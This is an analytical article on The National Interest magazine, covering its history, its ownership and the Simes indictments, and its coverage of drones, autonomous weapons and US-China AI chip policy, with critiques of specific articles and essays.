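# The National Interest magazine and its coverage of military AI and drones

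## The magazine, its owner and how it publishes

The National Interest is an American online magazine about foreign policy, defense and military hardware. It began in 1985 as a quarterly journal, and since 2001 it has belonged to a Washington think tank, now called the Center for the National Interest, which former President Richard Nixon set up in 1994. The magazine is broadly realist, meaning its writers tend to explain what states do by power and security more than by ideals. It covers military AI and drones mainly through hardware pieces and policy essays. Hardware pieces are short articles about a single weapon, vehicle or military program, usually by a staff or regular writer. In policy essays, outside authors argue for a U.S. policy. Many of these essays run in Techland, the magazine's technology blog.

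### From quarterly to website

Irving Kristol, the first publisher, was a leading neoconservative, part of a group on the American right that wanted the country to use its power boldly and in support of democracy. The founding editors were Owen Harries, an Australian scholar and diplomat, and Robert W. Tucker, an American scholar. According to the magazine's About page, the two editors wanted articles on the "content, conduct, and making of American foreign policy" and the ideas behind it, not on world affairs in general. Under that rule, an article about a Chinese weapon is largely about what Washington should do.

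In the opening issue, Kristol argued that liberal internationalism, the policy of working through alliances, law and international bodies, was coming to an end. He predicted that the United States would become "far less inhibited in its use of military power", whether or not its allies approved. The record since then is mixed. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over French and German objections, looks much like what he described, but a broad coalition fought the 1991 Gulf War under United Nations resolutions.

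The magazine published its best-known article, "The End of History?" by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in the summer of 1989. The article argued that liberal democracy and market capitalism might be the final form of human government. Harries and Tucker printed a set of replies in the same issue, including one from their own publisher, who wrote, "I don't believe a word of it." The editors' later account describes that exchange as the moment the magazine found its purpose, which was to host debates, above all between neoconservatives and realists. Its authors in those years ranged from the Democratic senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan to Jeane Kirkpatrick, Ronald Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations.

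The Nixon Center, as the think tank was then called, bought the magazine in 2001, though its website dates its role as publisher from 2000. The center was firmly on the realist side of the old argument, and in 2005 ten people on the masthead resigned, including Fukuyama, who objected to what he saw as excessive realism backed by the center. The group founded a rival journal, The American Interest, and much of the debate the magazine had once hosted now took place between the two publications.

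The National Interest appeared in print until January 2023. It had about 10,000 subscribers in the 1990s and about 2,000 when the print edition closed. Politico reported at the time that money problems had caused the closure. Some reference works still list the magazine as bimonthly, which was its print schedule, but its editors now call it an "online publication".

### Realism, restraint and the vocabulary of drones

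Realism is the view that states act mainly out of concern for power and security in a world with no authority above them. In an earlier self-description, preserved in ChinaFile's *National Interest*, the magazine presents realism as the approach that best serves American interests and links it to Disraeli, Bismarck and Henry Kissinger.

Realism is often confused with restraint, the position that the United States should use force less and take on fewer commitments abroad. Many advocates of restraint use realist reasoning, but realists can also favor a larger arsenal or go to war, as Bismarck did three times in seven years. Knowing only that the magazine is realist is therefore not enough to predict whether a given article will support more drones or fewer.

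An author's conclusions depend heavily on how they treat the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive arming makes others feel less safe, so that they arm too. If China built a large fleet of armed drones, one realist would conclude that the United States must build a larger one. Another would point out that Beijing may have been reacting to American weapons, and that a larger American fleet would prompt another round of arming. Realists consider both arguments respectable, though they lead to opposite conclusions about military spending.

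A drone is an uncrewed air, land or sea vehicle steered by a person or by software. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The American MQ-9 Reaper is a drone, but its crew flies it from the ground and decides when to fire, so in ordinary use it is not an autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy is both, because after launch it searches an area for enemy radar signals and dives on the source by itself. Many systems fall between these two, with software flying the vehicle and a person choosing the target. An article that calls all of them "AI drones" leaves out who decides to attack, which is the subject of most of the legal and moral argument.

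### How an article reaches the reader

Jacob Heilbrunn, a journalist, has edited the magazine since 2013, longer than anyone since Harries. The Center for the National Interest's undated *Staff* list shows four other people in editorial posts at the magazine. They are James Himberger, managing editor; Christina Kristofic, director of editorial operations; Trevor Filseth, defense editor; and Emily Day, associate editor for the Energy World section. No title on the list mentions technology or AI. The closest is the think tank's senior fellow for alliances and emerging threats. Nobody is listed as a reporter or staff writer either, which suggests that the people who regularly write the magazine's hardware pieces work outside the center's core staff.

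The magazine has a defense editor, which shows where it puts its effort. The first sentence of its self-description now lists military affairs and hardware alongside national security and foreign policy. The founders' note of 1985 did not include hardware as a separate subject.

Much of The National Interest's site is divided into blogs. The introduction to one of them, *Techland*, starts from great power competition, meaning rivalry among the strongest states, here chiefly the United States, China and Russia. It describes military prowess as "measured less in bullets and more in cyber capabilities" and states that the blog aims to understand how great power politics and technology mix. It does not mention drones or AI, but it presents technology as part of a contest between states, and a Techland article about the reliability of targeting software has to fit within that frame.

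Other blogs on the site have had different slants. InfluenceWatch's *The National Interest*, an entry in an online directory of policy groups, describes The Skeptics as a blog for a "restrained" foreign policy. An older menu from the magazine's site lists it with The Buzz, Korea Watch, Lebanon Watch and Silk Road Rivalries. The magazine has thus run a blog for advocates of restraint while publishing admiring articles about new weapons elsewhere on the site. A reader looking for "the magazine's view" of a weapon would first need to check which part of the site an article came from.

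The center's website invites submissions from outside authors, and Heilbrunn also commissions outside essays, many of them from younger writers. The magazine's regular hardware writers cover whatever ship or missile is in the news, often without special knowledge of that system, so their figures for range, price and delivery date are worth checking, along with the sources. An outside essayist may know the subject very well but also have a stake in it, as a former official, a company executive or an adviser to one, so the author's note at the end deserves as much attention as the argument. The most prominent outside essayist to have written for the magazine on AI is Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021.

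According to its About page, everything on The National Interest's site is "opinion or analysis unless marked otherwise". Newspapers generally do the reverse, treating news as the default and labelling opinion. The magazine's rule applies equally to an essay calling for a new China policy and to a hardware piece that reads like a news report, with a headline about a new drone and a paragraph of specifications. The rule is honest as far as it goes, but it leaves readers to check factual claims themselves, and a wrong figure for a drone's range is still a factual error in an opinion piece.

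The magazine has a corrections policy for such errors. The editors note corrections at the bottom of the article and give an email address for readers who spot a mistake. People who saw only the headline, or who read a copy on another site, are unlikely to see the note. The About page doesn't describe how anyone checks figures before publication. For a claim about a weapon's performance, it is therefore safest to follow the article's link to the manufacturer, the military service or the original news report, and to treat a claim without a link as the author's word.

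The writers of such pieces also move between sites. InfluenceWatch lists Harry Kazianis as executive editor, but the center's staff list does not include him. Kazianis and Brandon Weichert, who wrote many of the magazine's articles on weapons, have both gone on to similar defense sites. Two articles on different sites that make the same claim about a Chinese missile may therefore share an author, a former editor or a single original source, and should not count as independent confirmation until someone has checked.

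### Money

The center is a nonprofit. According to the Center for the National Interest's *About the Center*, it takes money from foundations, companies and individuals, but accepts foreign funds only from institutions and people "in allied or partner nations". That rule would exclude Russian and Chinese donors but not, for example, a defense company in an allied country. The page lists no donors or amounts, so it doesn't show whether the companies include arms makers or AI firms, which would be relevant to the magazine's coverage of weapons.

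The available figures on the center's size are old. Its budget in 2006 was $1.6 million, which is small for a Washington think tank that also publishes a magazine. Advertising provides some additional income, or once did, since the older site menu includes a page for advertisers. Websites that depend on advertising generally earn more when they get more page views, which gives any publisher a reason to prefer frequent short articles with dramatic headlines. The center's description of itself does not include the traffic and revenue figures needed to judge how far this explains the stream of articles on military hardware.

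### Dimitri Simes and the charge of Kremlin sympathy

Complaints that the center was soft on Russia began before Trump entered politics. Dimitri Simes, who left the Soviet Union for the United States in 1973 and later advised Nixon, ran the center from its founding. In 2008 he criticized John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate, for denouncing Russia's invasion of Georgia. Members of the Nixon family's foundation, of which the center was then a division, held this against Simes. It was one of the grievances that led the center to separate from the foundation in 2011, when it became independent and took its present name.

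In 2015 the magazine published "The Bear and the Elephant", an article by Maria Butina, a Russian gun-rights activist, who argued that relations with Moscow could improve only under a Republican president. Butina pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to act as an unregistered Russian agent. In April 2016 the center hosted Trump's first major foreign policy speech, and it later dismissed a fellow who had criticized that decision in print. In Politico that April, the journalist James Kirchick called the magazine and its parent "two of the most Kremlin-sympathetic institutions in the nation's capital".

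How convincing that judgment is depends partly on what one means by sympathy. A realist who thinks Russia is too strong to ignore, and Ukraine or Georgia too distant to fight for, will recommend much of what the Kremlin would like to hear, but may have no fondness for the Kremlin. Kirchick's case is better at showing where the center's leadership stood than at proving why. Special Counsel Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, looked into the Trump campaign's dealings with Simes and the center. His final report found no evidence of wrongdoing by either, though the investigation reportedly cost the center money. Judging their political outlook was not Mueller's job, so the report could not settle that argument.

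Simes's work for Russian state television is harder to put down to realism. From 2018, while still head of the center, he hosted a talk show called *The Great Game* on Channel One. According to *On the Kremlin Payroll*, by the Russian news outlet Verstka, he moved to Russia six months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and left the center that December. He therefore worked for state television for more than four years while he was chief executive of the magazine's owner.

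The US Treasury sanctioned Channel One in 2022. In September 2024 federal prosecutors unsealed two indictments. One accuses Simes and his wife, Anastasia, of working for the channel in breach of the sanctions and conspiring to launder the proceeds. The other concerns art and antiques that Anastasia Simes allegedly supplied to a sanctioned Russian businessman. Prosecutors say Channel One gave the couple over $1 million, a car with a driver and an allowance for a Moscow apartment. The Justice Department's *Indictment* dates the start of the alleged scheme to no later than June 2022, about six months before Simes left the center. Neither the center nor the magazine is charged.

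These are allegations, and Simes denies wrongdoing. In remarks to Mother Jones (2024), he called the case "beneath the dignity of the Department of Justice", described it as punishment for his criticism of American support for Ukraine, and indicated that he would not return to face trial. In the last reported step, on May 4, 2026, he asked the court to dismiss the charges on First Amendment grounds, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Pundit Who Worked for Russian TV Challenges Charges* (2026). Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek was skeptical at first but found the arguments stronger than she had expected, according to Stanford Law School's *American Commentator Who Worked for Russian TV Challenges Biden-era Charges* (2026). She agrees with Simes that the government may not use sanctions on journalistic outlets to stop propaganda from spreading. A court could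 still decide that the case is about payments from a sanctioned company and not about speech.

The payments appear to have continued. Verstka calculated from leaked Russian government data that Channel One paid Simes about $3.5 million between September 2022 and July 2026, almost all of it after he left the center. Paul J. Saunders, a former State Department official, became the center's president in early 2024. The center's description of itself does not directly answer Kirchick or the indictments. The closest it comes is its rule against money from countries that are not allies or partners. Neither that description nor the magazine's own history mentions Simes, who ran the institution for 28 years.

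## Articles on drones and autonomous weapons

### The parts of a hardware piece

The National Interest publishes articles on military hardware at a fast pace. QOSHE, a website that collects columns from many outlets, lists 50 articles that Brandon Weichert wrote for the magazine in about three weeks of July 2025, more than two a day. Several are about American jets of the 1950s, and none of the 50 headlines mentions a drone, a robot or AI. When the magazine's regular writers write about drones, they use the same form as for aircraft, ships and missiles.

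A typical piece starts from an event, such as a test, a sale or a budget request. The writer takes the facts from a press release, a video or another outlet's report, adds the weapon's range, weight or price, compares the weapon with a rival's and gives a verdict. Weichert's headlines often show only one of these parts. One reports that the Air Force wants $738 million to double its production of a missile. Another compares a Russian helicopter with an American one under the question "Who Wins?", and a third calls scrapping the A-10 attack plane "a Terrible Mistake". The comparison is often the weakest part, since crews, maintenance and nearby air defenses usually matter more than a helicopter's lifting capacity.

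*Are Main Battle Tanks Becoming Obsolete?*, which had appeared by January 2026, draws on its author's podcast interview with Daniel L. Davis, a colleague and retired Army lieutenant colonel. Davis said the war in Ukraine had fundamentally changed the tank's role but had not made it obsolete. He spent his career in armor and fought in the 1991 Gulf War, so he is well qualified to judge. Still, this is one expert's opinion, and a careful reader would want to compare it with loss figures and the experience of Ukrainian crews.

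Three headlines from late July 2025 on QOSHE's list for the magazine make claims about drones that can be checked against other sources. In one, Peter Suciu asks whether Russia's "Shturm" tank is "Really Autonomous". The Shturm is a project to turn T-72 tanks into assault vehicles that can fight with nobody inside, and an analyst known as Andrei_bt had just shared video of a test. Army Recognition's *Russia tests first autonomous T-72 Shturm tank to breach Ukrainian defenses* reports that one of the tanks in the footage visibly had a crew, and concludes that neither remote operation nor autonomy was fully in place. Militarnyi's *Russia Debuts Shturm Robotic Assault System* describes the vehicle as remotely operated, with the option of a crew. Both reports rely on the same video, so they are not independent.

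A remotely operated tank is a drone but not an autonomous weapon, so the answer to Suciu's question is no. Defense Magazine's *Russia's answer to FPV drones* puts fully autonomous fire control for ground combat well in the future. Suciu was wiser to pose the matter as a question than Army Recognition was to call the tank autonomous in a headline that its own report contradicts.

Weichert's headline about new naval drones in Russia's "July Storm" exercises wrongly places the exercises in the Black Sea. A Russian Defence Ministry summary carried by Sputnik lists the Pacific and Arctic Oceans and the Baltic and Caspian Seas. Army Recognition's *Russia prepares for naval confrontation with NATO by demonstrating new sea drone* places the drone demonstration in the Baltic on July 26. The difference matters because Ukraine has used sea drones against the Russian fleet in the Black Sea, while the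 Baltic is ringed by NATO members. Editors often write headlines, so the mistake may not be Weichert's.

How much "firepower" Russia showed is debatable. Army Recognition noted that the boat closely resembled Ukrainian designs and judged the event more a message than a tactical breakthrough. Naval News' *Russia's Naval Shift* took it more seriously, as a possible sign that the Russian navy was starting to treat such boats as offensive weapons and not just training targets.

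William Lawson's headline "The US Army Is Teaching Drones to Fight in the Dark" literally means that software is learning something, but the Army could equally be teaching soldiers to fly drones at night. The analyst Kateryna Bondar told the public radio station WFAE (2026) that Ukrainian troops attribute 80% of a strike mission's success to the operator's skill, "despite all the cool software". That figure is a front-line rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it suggests that headlines about teaching drones may overlook most of what makes a mission succeed.

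### The Abrams figure

A July 2025 complaint about sourcing involved mistakes on both sides. FakeOff's *Kremlin's Voice in Washington* (2025) attacked an article by Maya Carlin, one of the magazine's hardware writers, about the M1 Abrams tanks that the United States gave Ukraine. By FakeOff's account, Carlin wrote in 2024 that Ukraine had lost 27 of its 31 Abrams, or 87%, citing only Military Watch Magazine. FakeOff objected that Military Watch has no verifiable editorial staff, and that the claim came with no images and no confirmation from the Pentagon or the Ukrainian military.

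If that account is accurate, the objection is fair, because an exact count of wartime losses needs better support than a single outlet whose editors nobody can identify. In July 2025 the Russian site www1.ru (2025) also reported Military Watch's praise for the Shturm as the view of a "Western magazine", which made it sound like an outside endorsement. This report doesn't show who runs Military Watch, and FakeOff's statement that the magazine has "known ties to Russian propaganda networks" needs separate evidence.

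FakeOff offers no count of its own, however, so the figure could still be correct even if its source was poor. A tally limited to photographed losses as of the date of Carlin's article would settle the question.

The complaint also contains errors. It says that Dimitri Simes founded The National Interest, but Irving Kristol was its first publisher, and Simes ran the think tank that later bought it. It describes Simes as still in editorial control in 2025, more than two years after he left. It also calls the Abrams article "an intelligence operation in civilian clothes". Relying on one weak source is a common fault in hastily written articles about weapons, and is not evidence that Carlin was working for anyone.

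### Arguments for adoption, 2018 to 2021

The magazine's policy essays make longer arguments, and some of the older ones still help explain the debate. In *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* (2018), T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine officer at the National Defense University, argued that it was too late to debate whether weapons should be autonomous, since the United States had owned such weapons since 1979. He expected cheap sensors to spread them further soon. His examples include a $700 3D-printed imager light enough for a small drone, and image-recognition software that Google had released to the public. In his view, countries adopt any weapon that is practical, affordable and useful to them, apart from some weapons of mass destruction, and he noted that even a papal bull had failed to stop the crossbow.

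Hammes therefore wanted less argument about whether a person should approve each attack ("in the loop") or just be able to stop one ("on the loop"). He thought the important decisions came before launch. His model was Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. Crews decide in advance what the system may engage, choosing different settings for the crowded Persian Gulf and the open Pacific. They can intervene if something goes wrong, but they know they may be too slow, so they work hard on the settings. Hammes wanted the same discipline for weapons that nobody can supervise after launch, including rules on how many sensors must agree before the weapon attacks.

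This is practical advice, even for a reader who rejects the claim of inevitability. That claim is weaker, because a practical weapon doesn't always spread. In 1995 states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. The Aegis comparison is also limited, because the crew is on the ship, watching the same radar. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew had misread the aircraft's behavior, so the case is a warning about human judgment under pressure as much as about automation.

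Two later essays disagree about what was holding the military back. In The National Interest's *Morality Poses the Biggest Risk to Military Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), John Austerman, an adviser on armaments policy, argued that the technology had moved far beyond what elected officials would tolerate and that China would not wait for moral agreement. He proposed building trust in small steps. AI would first gather and sort information. Next, software on a single system, such as a gun turret, would identify possible targets and rank them for a commander. If that worked, the military would link more such systems under a person who could stop any of them. It would keep the public informed throughout.

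A Naval Academy graduate who had led a Marine Corps planning team on uncrewed systems replied in The National Interest's *Illiteracy, Not Morality, Is Holding Back Military Integration of Artificial Intelligence*. The author found that Marines on the team never doubted they could use such weapons ethically. The author blamed data illiteracy among senior officers and officials, who did not understand what data and machine learning could do. Some lacked the time or technical education to keep up, while others were attached to old equipment or to the idea that a human fighter decides every close battle. The author's best evidence is that the services barely used AI even in recruiting, training, logistics and maintenance, where nobody has to decide whom to kill. If moral doubt were the main obstacle, those uses should have advanced fastest.

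The essay's historical argument is weaker. It describes the Sidewinder, an air-to-air missile of the 1950s, as the first American autonomous weapon, and concludes that the military has handled the moral problem for over half a century. But a pilot chooses the Sidewinder's target, and the missile then follows the aircraft's heat. Decades of using it therefore provide little evidence about weapons that select their own targets.

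### How to slow the spread of lethal AI

In September 2024 the magazine published *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI*, an essay with a very different recommendation. Its authors, Anthony De Luca-Baratta and Josh Curtis, were master's students in international relations at Johns Hopkins. De Luca-Baratta had interned that summer at the center that owns the magazine.

The essay begins by comparing the cost of drones and missiles. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by its video feed, cost about $400 and destroyed its target 50 to 80 percent of the time. A Javelin anti-tank missile cost over $200,000 and succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Dividing price by success rate gives $500 to $800 per successful drone strike, against more than $220,000 for a Javelin. Even with large errors in these figures, the drone would still be far cheaper. WFAE reported that the Pentagon was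 initially paying about $5,000 per drone. At that price, a successful strike would cost $10,000 if half the drones missed.

Matching the blast of one heavy artillery shell takes dozens of FPV drones, each with its own pilot, and Russian jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone. AI could remove both limits. Software that coordinates a swarm would let one person direct many drones, and onboard software could finish an attack after the link is lost. Ukrainian developers were already working on the onboard software.

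De Luca-Baratta and Curtis concluded that precise firepower would become available to groups that could never afford it before, including poor states, terrorists and criminal gangs. They warned that the software might confuse civilians with soldiers, or friends with enemies, and start a fight that nobody intended. They also warned that if many countries connected AI to their command systems, events might move too fast for anyone to think. They noted that the United States and China had not agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command. Two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement was not a treaty and had no means of enforcement.

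The essay argues that treaties are too slow and bind only those who choose to obey. It proposes that the United States act first by borrowing a category from biology, "dual-use research of concern", which covers research that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. A task force of several agencies would define the category for AI and write safety rules. The president would bar federally funded researchers from publishing code for the most dangerous algorithms unless the Commerce Department's export-control bureau granted a waiver. The ban would mainly target swarm algorithms that can carry out an attack from start to finish. American researchers could still share such work on a closed platform, which countries with similar rules could join. The government would also tighten export rules for software and impose sanctions on irresponsible developers, even in allied countries.

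The article predicts that cheap drones will make up for their small explosive charges over time, but its own figures contradict this for artillery. An unguided shell costs $800 to $9,000, by its estimate. Matching the blast of one shell with three dozen FPV drones at $400 each would cost $14,400, whether or not they have pilots. The large savings come from replacing guided weapons.

The bigger problem is that American rules may not reach the people concerned. The essay opens with a small Ukrainian company whose drone chases its chief executive, who is riding a motorcycle down a dirt road, and describes volunteers building FPVs from commercial parts. A ban on publication by researchers with US funding would not apply to any of them, and the basic recognition software was already public when Hammes wrote in 2018. The proposal makes more sense for advanced swarm software, which fewer people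 can write. There it might gain some time, which is the proposal's minimum goal.

Events since then support their account of the incentives more than they support the remedy. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, reports that jamming in eastern Ukraine is cutting operators off from their machines while software carries out more of the missions. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield pressure will remove humans from targeting entirely.

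### Sixteen headlines

The longer essays disagree, but headlines may suggest the magazine's overall leaning. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons* is an undated page of links to articles, with one under "Featured", five under "Top Stories" and ten under "Stories". Below, headlines labeled "adoption" favor using such weapons or present them as a way to win. Those labeled "threat" stress danger from the weapons, and those labeled "limits" raise moral objections or the idea of stopping their spread.

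| Group | Number | Headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 8 | "Age of Machines: The U.S. Army Is Testing AI to Win the Future"; "An End to Exquisite Weapons"; "Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right"; "Best of Both Worlds: Inside the Army's Plans for Autonomous Weapons"; "Can Automation Offset the Military's Recruitment Problems?"; "Focus on the Human Element to Win the AI Arms Race"; "Swarming to Victory: Drones and the Future of Great Power Competition"; "Why Australia Needs Robot Tanks" |
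| Threat | 2 | "Killer Robots Are Coming to the Battlefield"; "Land Drones: China Is Deploying Scary New Killer Robots" |
| Limits | 2 | "Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?"; "Killer Robots: Moral Concerns Vs. Military Advantages" |
| Neutral description | 4 | "The Navy's Drone Build-Up Takes the Fight Below the Surface"; "How the Army Is Building a Fully Autonomous Fighting Force"; "Washington's Bet on AI Warfare"; "What's That In the Sky? An Army Robot Zeppelin" |

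Half the headlines favor adoption, but that count depends heavily on judgment. "Focus on the Human Element" and Hammes's "How We Get Them Right" could belong under limits, while "An End to Exquisite Weapons" and the headline question about recruitment could count as neutral. Moving those four would cut the adoption group from eight to four.

The list is also a poor sample. It is the first of at least four pages, and it doesn't show how the editors chose the top stories, one of which is Hammes's essay from 2018. The National Interest's *Networks* has 12 entries but only eight different headlines, because all four at the top appear again further down. One of those four urges the United States to "Let AI Run the Show". The National Interest's *Military Robotics* includes a headline that says Russia has a fighting robot but "It Isn't Very Good", which doesn't fit the simple view that the coverage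 hypes rivals. A fair count would need every article over a fixed period, with dates, and a second person to sort them independently.

### The arguments against outside evidence

Outside research mostly supports the "illiteracy" essay's view that problems inside the institution slow military AI, but not its claim of a single cause. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) finds that the American gap is institutional, not technological, and blames much of it on procurement. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks. Teaching generals about data would help, but it would not by itself fix Pentagon procurement.

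The war with Iran that began in February 2026 also fits the "illiteracy" essay's observation that the military applied AI to little besides finding and striking targets. In Iran, US forces used AI to sort intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes in a campaign that hit more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The same article predicts that wider use in logistics and maintenance will come only over the next few years.

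The essay's claim that American forces had become better than ever at sparing civilians now looks less secure. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war, which killed more than 170 people, mostly students. US officials told The New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Although this does not establish that AI chose the school, it does show that good targeting technology and long experience are not enough to prevent such a strike.

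Austerman's worry about morality resurfaced, but he had not predicted that a supplier would raise the objection. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to allow military use of their models for "all lawful purposes" and considered cutting ties with Anthropic, which insisted on some limits. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the company asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Moral limits did cause friction, but Pentagon leaders were pushing for fewer of them. The magazine's essays from 2018 to 2024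 all assume that the government will decide what limits to set, and none considers a company that refuses the government's terms.

Salinas and LeVay (2025), in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, cite estimates that drones cause 60 to 70 percent of casualties in Ukraine. That is an enormous change for soldiers in the trenches, but part of the share may reflect a shortage of artillery shells. The 2024 essay on lethal AI noted that in March 2024 Ukraine was firing about 2,000 shells a day, a fifth of the Russian rate, and that drones helped fill the gap. An army with plenty of artillery might rely on drones less.

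In *The Drone and AI Delusion* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Secretary of Defense Rock argues that technology investors mistake a tactical disruption for a strategic transformation. The evidence from Ukraine favors this position for now, since both sides have huge numbers of drones and neither has won the war with them. Better autonomy could change that. The Foreign Affairs essay predicts that autonomous systems will very soon stop operating individually and will, over time, form large units that coordinate without human help. Articles about military hardware rarely need to take a position in this debate, because they can assess one weapon without considering how the enemy will adapt.

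It is harder to test whether large numbers of autonomous weapons feed a security dilemma. *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) describes a Pentagon that is speeding up its use of AI across all its mission areas, which a rival could take as a reason to arm too. There is good theoretical support for taking that possibility seriously. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Hammes's own essay describes the second condition, arguing that the growing range of new weapons makes it impossible to define one as purely offensive, since the same missile could hit an aircraft on its way to attack or on the runway at home. Hammes used this to argue against banning offensive systems, but it also explains why an American promise that a drone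 fleet was for defense would do little to reassure China.

The first condition is less clear. In Ukraine, drones have made it very dangerous to advance across open ground, which helps the defender. If that holds elsewhere, a country such as Taiwan could buy thousands of short-range drones without alarming its neighbors much. Long-range swarms that could destroy an air force on the ground would have the opposite effect. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not just whether it is autonomous. A rival judging the threat has the same problem with less information, because a software update can change how much a drone decides for itself without changing how it looks.

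## Essays on AI competition between the United States and China

The magazine's essays on AI policy mainly argue that AI will determine which countries are rich and militarily strong, that China is the main rival, and that the United States must therefore stay ahead. Former national security adviser Robert O'Brien (2025) made this argument in *America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance*, published two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. He expected competition between the two countries to define the century and thought the winner would "likely be the nation that dominates the tech sector".

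O'Brien largely took the first premise for granted. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a May 2026 paper from American Global Strategies, the consultancy he chairs, defends it more fully. The paper argues that AI is useful in nearly every sector, from factories to intelligence analysis and missile guidance, so a country that falls behind could become dependent on foreign technology and open to coercion. That is a good reason to think AI matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the leading country wins everything. Electricity was useful everywhere too, and countries that had not invented the dynamo grew rich by adopting it. The paper partly accepts this point, since it treats worldwide adoption of American AI as a separate goal alongside invention.

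The second premise is better supported. Even Hass and Chan, who support cooperation, describe the two countries in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* as the developers of the world's most advanced AI systems.

But people who accept both premises can still disagree about chips. One policy is to sell American chips widely, so that other countries build on American technology instead of China's. Another is to withhold them, so that Chinese companies have less computing power. O'Brien argued for wide sales to partners and allies in January 2025. By that summer, his former deputy, Matt Pottinger, was campaigning to keep a particular chip out of China.

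### O'Brien's case against the diffusion rule

In January, O'Brien criticized the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, a set of export controls covering most of the world. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule aimed to keep adversaries from getting what they need to build advanced AI, and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The version published later that month left 18 close allies largely free to buy and capped purchases by most other countries.

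O'Brien predicted that American firms would lose foreign AI customers to the Chinese company Huawei, which would have subsidies and diplomatic help from Beijing, and that China would end up controlling the market. He therefore wanted the rule rejected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

O'Brien's argument is weak on Huawei, which could not have supplied the world in 2025. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* cites a Commerce Department figure of 200,000 advanced AI chips for Huawei that year and other estimates of about 1 million, against roughly 10 million from Nvidia, the leading American designer. Even if Huawei had exported every chip, it could have replaced no more than a tenth of Nvidia's output. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts a year's production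 of Huawei's newest chips at 750,000, equal to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Both publications favor limits on sales, but the gap is so large that O'Brien's prediction of a global monopoly would fail even if their estimates were well off.

His argument is stronger for software. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the rule would push countries in its middle tier toward open models, which anyone may download and run, because the rule exempted such models from controls. Chinese companies contribute the most open models. A shortage of Huawei chips would limit hardware exports, but it would not stop other countries from downloading free models.

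O'Brien's essay also leaves out the problem of Chinese companies buying chips through other countries. Quartz (2026) reported that a gap opened after the administration dropped the rule, and that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms, in Malaysia for example, may have bought advanced Nvidia chips without the required licenses. The Commerce Department maintains that licensing requirements from 2023 applied throughout. If so, the problem was partly enforcement, but a country deciding whether to scrap the rule still needed to weigh the risk of such purchases against lost sales.

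### The July essay and the H20

O'Brien (2025) returned to the subject on July 29 in Techland with *Export Controls Aren't Enough to Beat China's AI*. The headline's claim is easy to defend. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) likewise finds that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with steady investment in domestic innovation. This doesn't mean Washington should loosen its existing controls, since they can be worth keeping even if they are insufficient.

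That distinction mattered because Nvidia had just announced that it would resume sales to China of the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, after the U.S. government promised licenses. On July 28, the day before O'Brien's essay appeared, twenty national security experts, including Pottinger, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter about the sales, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025). Two weeks later, Pottinger and Liza Tobin argued in The Free Press' *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025) that China badly needed the H20 and that Trump should have kept the ban.

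The 2026 paper from O'Brien's firm, American Global Strategies, goes further than his headline. It suggests that export controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness" because they hurt American sellers more as China develops substitutes. It would keep narrow controls on key chokepoints. But advanced chips are an obvious candidate for such controls, and the paper itself describes China as still far behind in technology. Its case for looser controls depends on Chinese substitutes being available in quantity, which the production figures do not yet support.

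### O'Brien's business interests

O'Brien co-founded and chairs American Global Strategies. He also has a seat on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and joined the advisory board of Strider, a strategic intelligence company, in July 2025. Strider announced the appointment five days before the July essay, and GovConWire reported that he would help advance the company's AI strategy. These roles tie him to the technology business and to the administration whose policy he was discussing, but they don't establish an interest in chip sales.

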